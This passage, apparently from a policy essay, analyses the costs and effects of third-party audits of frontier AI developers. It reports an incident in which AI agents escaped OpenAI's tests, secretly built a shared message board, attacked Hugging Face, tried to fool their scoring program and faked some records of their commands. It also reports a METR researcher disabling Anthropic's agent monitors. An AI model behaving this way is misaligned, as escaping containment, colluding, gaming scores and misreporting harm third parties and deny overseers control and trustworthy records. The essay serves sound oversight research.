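OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires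 Three Safety Researchers*.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning (post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

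The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership. They urged it to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to third-party evaluators, according to KJZZ.

OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The effect on audits may be similar either way. Staff who don't know which conversations could get them fired will tell an auditor less, and the auditor's detection rate will fall even if it reports everything it finds. An audit agreement could reduce that risk by stating in advance what employees may share and having someone other than the developer decide whether they broke the rules.

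## What have audits cost, and what have they changed?

The running example assumes that an audit costs 5 and that somebody acts on every flag, but there is little evidence to check either assumption. Two of the best-known auditors of frontier AI, METR and AVERI, don't charge developers, so their work has no market price.

### What auditors spend

METR is funded mainly by donations, plus a little income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, though they give it large numbers of free tokens. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a page in a database of charities, puts METR's 2025 operating budget at $8.2 million. That figure comes from an AI-written summary, so it is only a rough guide.

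If the example's units are millions of dollars, an audit costing 5 would have used about 60% of METR's 2025 budget. Real assessments seem to cost METR much less. In the six months to August 2026, it published its review of Anthropic's R&D claim, its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a study of the risks from internal models at four companies, and an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. At the 2025 rate, METR would have spent $4.1 million in those six months, or about $1 million per project even if all of it went to these four. METR has been hiring, so its 2026 budget is probably larger.

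The exact fee has a limited effect on whether an audit is worth running. Cutting the accurate auditor's fee from 5 to 1 would only slightly widen the range of priors in which the audit is worth running, from 1.9–29.3% to 1.4–30.7%. At a fee of 20, the range would still run from 3.7% to 24.1%.

An auditor's budget also leaves out what developers provide for free. The three Hugging Face investigators used roughly $400,000 of free computing in six days, or about $22,000 per person-day on site. Staff are expensive too. METR's founder writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with the AI companies for the people it hires.

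Deeper audits take longer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or evaded the monitors with modest effort. A test of the finished model could not have revealed this weakness. METR now thinks assessing a whole company at intervals is more promising than assessing each model at release. That would also spread the work of setting up access over several models.

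### What a public auditor would need

Stein and Gandhi estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees for auditing, as nuclear safety and life sciences regulators do. They call this a rough first approximation and note that an industry's size may be a poor guide to how much auditing it needs.

Suppose such a body had 300 staff who cost $250,000 each, a figure chosen only for illustration. It would spend $75 million a year, or about $6 million for each of the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by May 2025. That is close to the 5 in the running example, but it would pay for a year's work on each company.

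Stein and Gandhi propose that the body run the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and leave most checks of company governance and security to private auditors under public supervision. Britain already has some of this capacity. Its AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in two years, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026).

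### Delay and staff time

Delaying a release can lose more value than paying the audit fee. Suppose a system will be on the market for a year, and its benefit and any harm build up evenly over that time. At *p* = 5%, a release checked by the accurate auditor is worth 75.5 on average, so each month of delay loses 6.3. The audit is worthwhile if it delays the release by no more than about four months.

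Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders examine a model while the developer is still training it. MINT Lab reports that Apollo is optimistic about the cost because this work would run alongside training instead of delaying the release.

Developers can also save time and trouble by giving auditors less access and information, but this makes the audit worse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. In the running example, cutting the fee from 5 to 1 saves 4, but if the cheaper audit caught 70% of false claims instead of 80%, the harm prevented would fall by 5 at *p* = 5%.

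Nobody seems to have published how many hours a developer's staff spend on an audit. The Hugging Face investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and other OpenAI staff had to assemble data for the investigators while OpenAI was still dealing with the incident.

### The risk of a leak

Access creates a further cost because an auditor, or someone who hacks the auditor, could expose the developer's secrets. Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with Google's support. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and identified seven security risks:

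- theft of the model itself
- reconstruction of its capabilities from its answers
- tampering with the model
- discovery of ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- theft of login details
- access that continues after the audit should have ended

Hurel and colleagues then rate how severe each risk is for six types of access, ranging from asking the model questions to using the developer's computing infrastructure. This lets a developer match its precautions to the audit. If an auditor only needs to question a model for two weeks, the developer can provide an account that allows only that and then expires. The ratings are expert judgments of severity and don't measure how likely a leak is.

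The chance of a leak could decide whether an audit is worth running. At *p* = 5%, the accurate audit is worth 19.2 after its fee and a month's delay. If a leak of the model's weights would cost society 1,000, a 1.9% chance of one would cancel out that value.

AVERI's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shows how hardware can reduce this risk. The test ran in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. MINT Lab describes the design:

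1. Google supplies the code that runs the model, and the auditor supplies the questions. Both must approve the code before it runs.
2. Google may hide parts of its code that contain trade secrets, but those parts can use only functions from an agreed list. None of these can reach the network, so the hidden code can't send the questions to Google.
3. The hardware certifies which code is running. The model's weights and the questions then enter the enclave in encrypted form.
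4. The results go only to the party that both sides agreed on in advance. In this test, only AVERI could decrypt its results.

Computing overhead was under 5%, according to the pilot's technical report. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort, though later audits may be able to reuse much of that work.

The pilot fell short of the design. AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services signed and checked the hardware's certificate. The model was also small enough to run on a single chip. Even a perfect enclave would protect only the weights and the questions. An auditor who finds a way around a safeguard still knows it afterwards, and an enclave can't help with interviews or internal messages.

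### How often do companies act on findings?

The largest study of this question is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports on frontier models, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and divided them into 1,120 findings.

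Casper and his co-authors classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks, and 179 of the 211 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

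The remaining 14% does not measure how often companies act. A company that fixes a problem quietly counts as not having responded, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about some security flaws. But a company may also credit an evaluator with a fix it had already planned. The sample also includes academic work that no developer asked for, and a developer may pay more attention to an auditor it invited.

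Still, the value of an audit depends heavily on this share. Let *y* be the probability that a flag leads to a hold that would not have happened otherwise. When the default is to release, the value of the audit after its cost becomes

*y*·(*p*·*s*·*H* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*B*) − *c*

Setting this to zero gives a break-even *y* of 5/30.5, or 16.4%, for the accurate auditor at *p* = 5%.

If *y* were 14%, the accurate audit would lose about 0.7. But if companies had also quietly dealt with just five of the other 154 findings, the share would be 16.8% and the audit would be worth running. Also, many of the responses in the study were fixes that let a product stay on the market. If a false alarm leads only to a harmless fix, it does society almost no harm, and the break-even share falls to 12.5%. We therefore can't tell from the study whether an audit like the one in the example would be worth running.

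An audit's value also depends on which flags the developer ignores. A developer might accept a false alarm about a minor product but resist a correct finding about its most profitable one. A developer that acted on every false alarm would have to act on 36% of the correct flags for the audit to break even.

Other uses of an audit need much more follow-through. The shares below are for the accurate auditor.

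| Use of the audit | Share of flags that must lead to action |
|---|---|
| Stopping a release that would otherwise go ahead (*p* = 5%) | 16.4% |
| The same, if false alarms cost nothing | 12.5% |
| Deterring a false claim by a developer with *W* = 300, if every claim is audited | 31% |
| Allowing a release that would otherwise be held (*p* = 20%) | 82% |

The last figure is high because ignoring a flag does more harm when the system would have stayed off the market without an audit. If the developer can use the audit to reopen that decision and then release the system despite a flag, society loses an average of 152 per audit compared with enforcing the flags. A government that lets developers gain permission through audits must therefore be able to enforce nearly all flags.

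### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The attack began in July 2026, when agents escaped from OpenAI's tests of how well they could turn software flaws into working attacks. The three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR.

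They took no payment apart from the computing credits. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They could ask for more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI had cut off access to the main model involved.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. They also admitted that, in some editing decisions, they considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again.

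The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had built a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for a way to fool the program that would score them. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In about 7% of the records, agents had also faked some of the commands they appeared to run, so such records could mislead an auditor who relies on them.

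More access improved the investigation. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 records for it, chosen because they contained signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set. The three investigators couldn't read it all, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. This model had taken part in the attack, and it made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time.

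### What would have changed anyway?

OpenAI made large changes after the attack, but it had begun some of them before the investigators arrived.

| Change | Date | Could the investigation have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter controls on infrastructure, which slowed research | Announced July 21 | No, because OpenAI and the investigators agreed terms on July 29 |
| Public disclosure of the message board | August 5 | Possibly, since the first visit had ended |
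| Pause in some training, stronger monitoring and a rewrite of OpenAI's safety framework | Announced August 18 | Possibly, but OpenAI gave other reasons |
| A fuller set of the agents' records for outsiders to examine | By the third visit, August 15–16 | Yes |
| An independent public account of the agents' reasoning | August 26 | Yes |

OpenAI announced the first controls in its initial statement on the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company had described the message board at a security conference three weeks before the investigators' report came out. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked the August 18 measures to the attack and to the growing abilities of its next model, Astra.

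OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists further measures, including better isolation of test environments, monitoring of agents' reasoning in more of the company's training and tests, and training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken. OpenAI credits none of these to the investigators, although its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says their work "informed its own analysis". The investigators had shared private drafts with OpenAI by then, so they may have had some influence. But OpenAI had strong reasons to act without them, and judging its planned fixes was outside the investigators' remit.

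The effect on public knowledge is clearer. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) uses the investigators' data on individual agents to model mathematically when such agents join an attack. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done that from the company's own summary. Nevertheless, a commenter on the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for claiming credit for an independent investigation while setting very restrictive terms.

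The investigation didn't have to change much to repay its cost. If it cost $1 million in total, including everyone's time, it would break even by reducing the chance of a billion-dollar harm by 0.1 percentage points. We can't tell from the published record whether it did.

A broader investigation would have cost more. METR has proposed that outsiders trace such behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

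The most consequential ignored warning in this case came from inside OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden access to the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant the team's observation was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI paid no audit fee for the warning, but the warning prevented nothing because it never reached the people who could have acted on it.

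### The figures still missing

A real cost-benefit estimate would need several figures that nobody has published:

- the hours that auditors and developers' staff spend on each audit, and the value of free computing
- the number of days by which audits delay releases
- how often auditors' access leads to a leak, and what the leak costs
- the share of findings that developers act on, including private fixes, and the share they would have acted on anyway
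- the harm that those actions prevent
- the number of false claims that developers never make because they expect an audit

Developers and auditors could record the first two at little cost. To find out what an audit changed, a developer could write down its planned decision before seeing the result and give the auditor a sealed copy. Stein and Gandhi go further and recommend that developers commit before an audit to specific actions for specific results. That would make it harder for a developer to ignore a finding and easier to see if it did.
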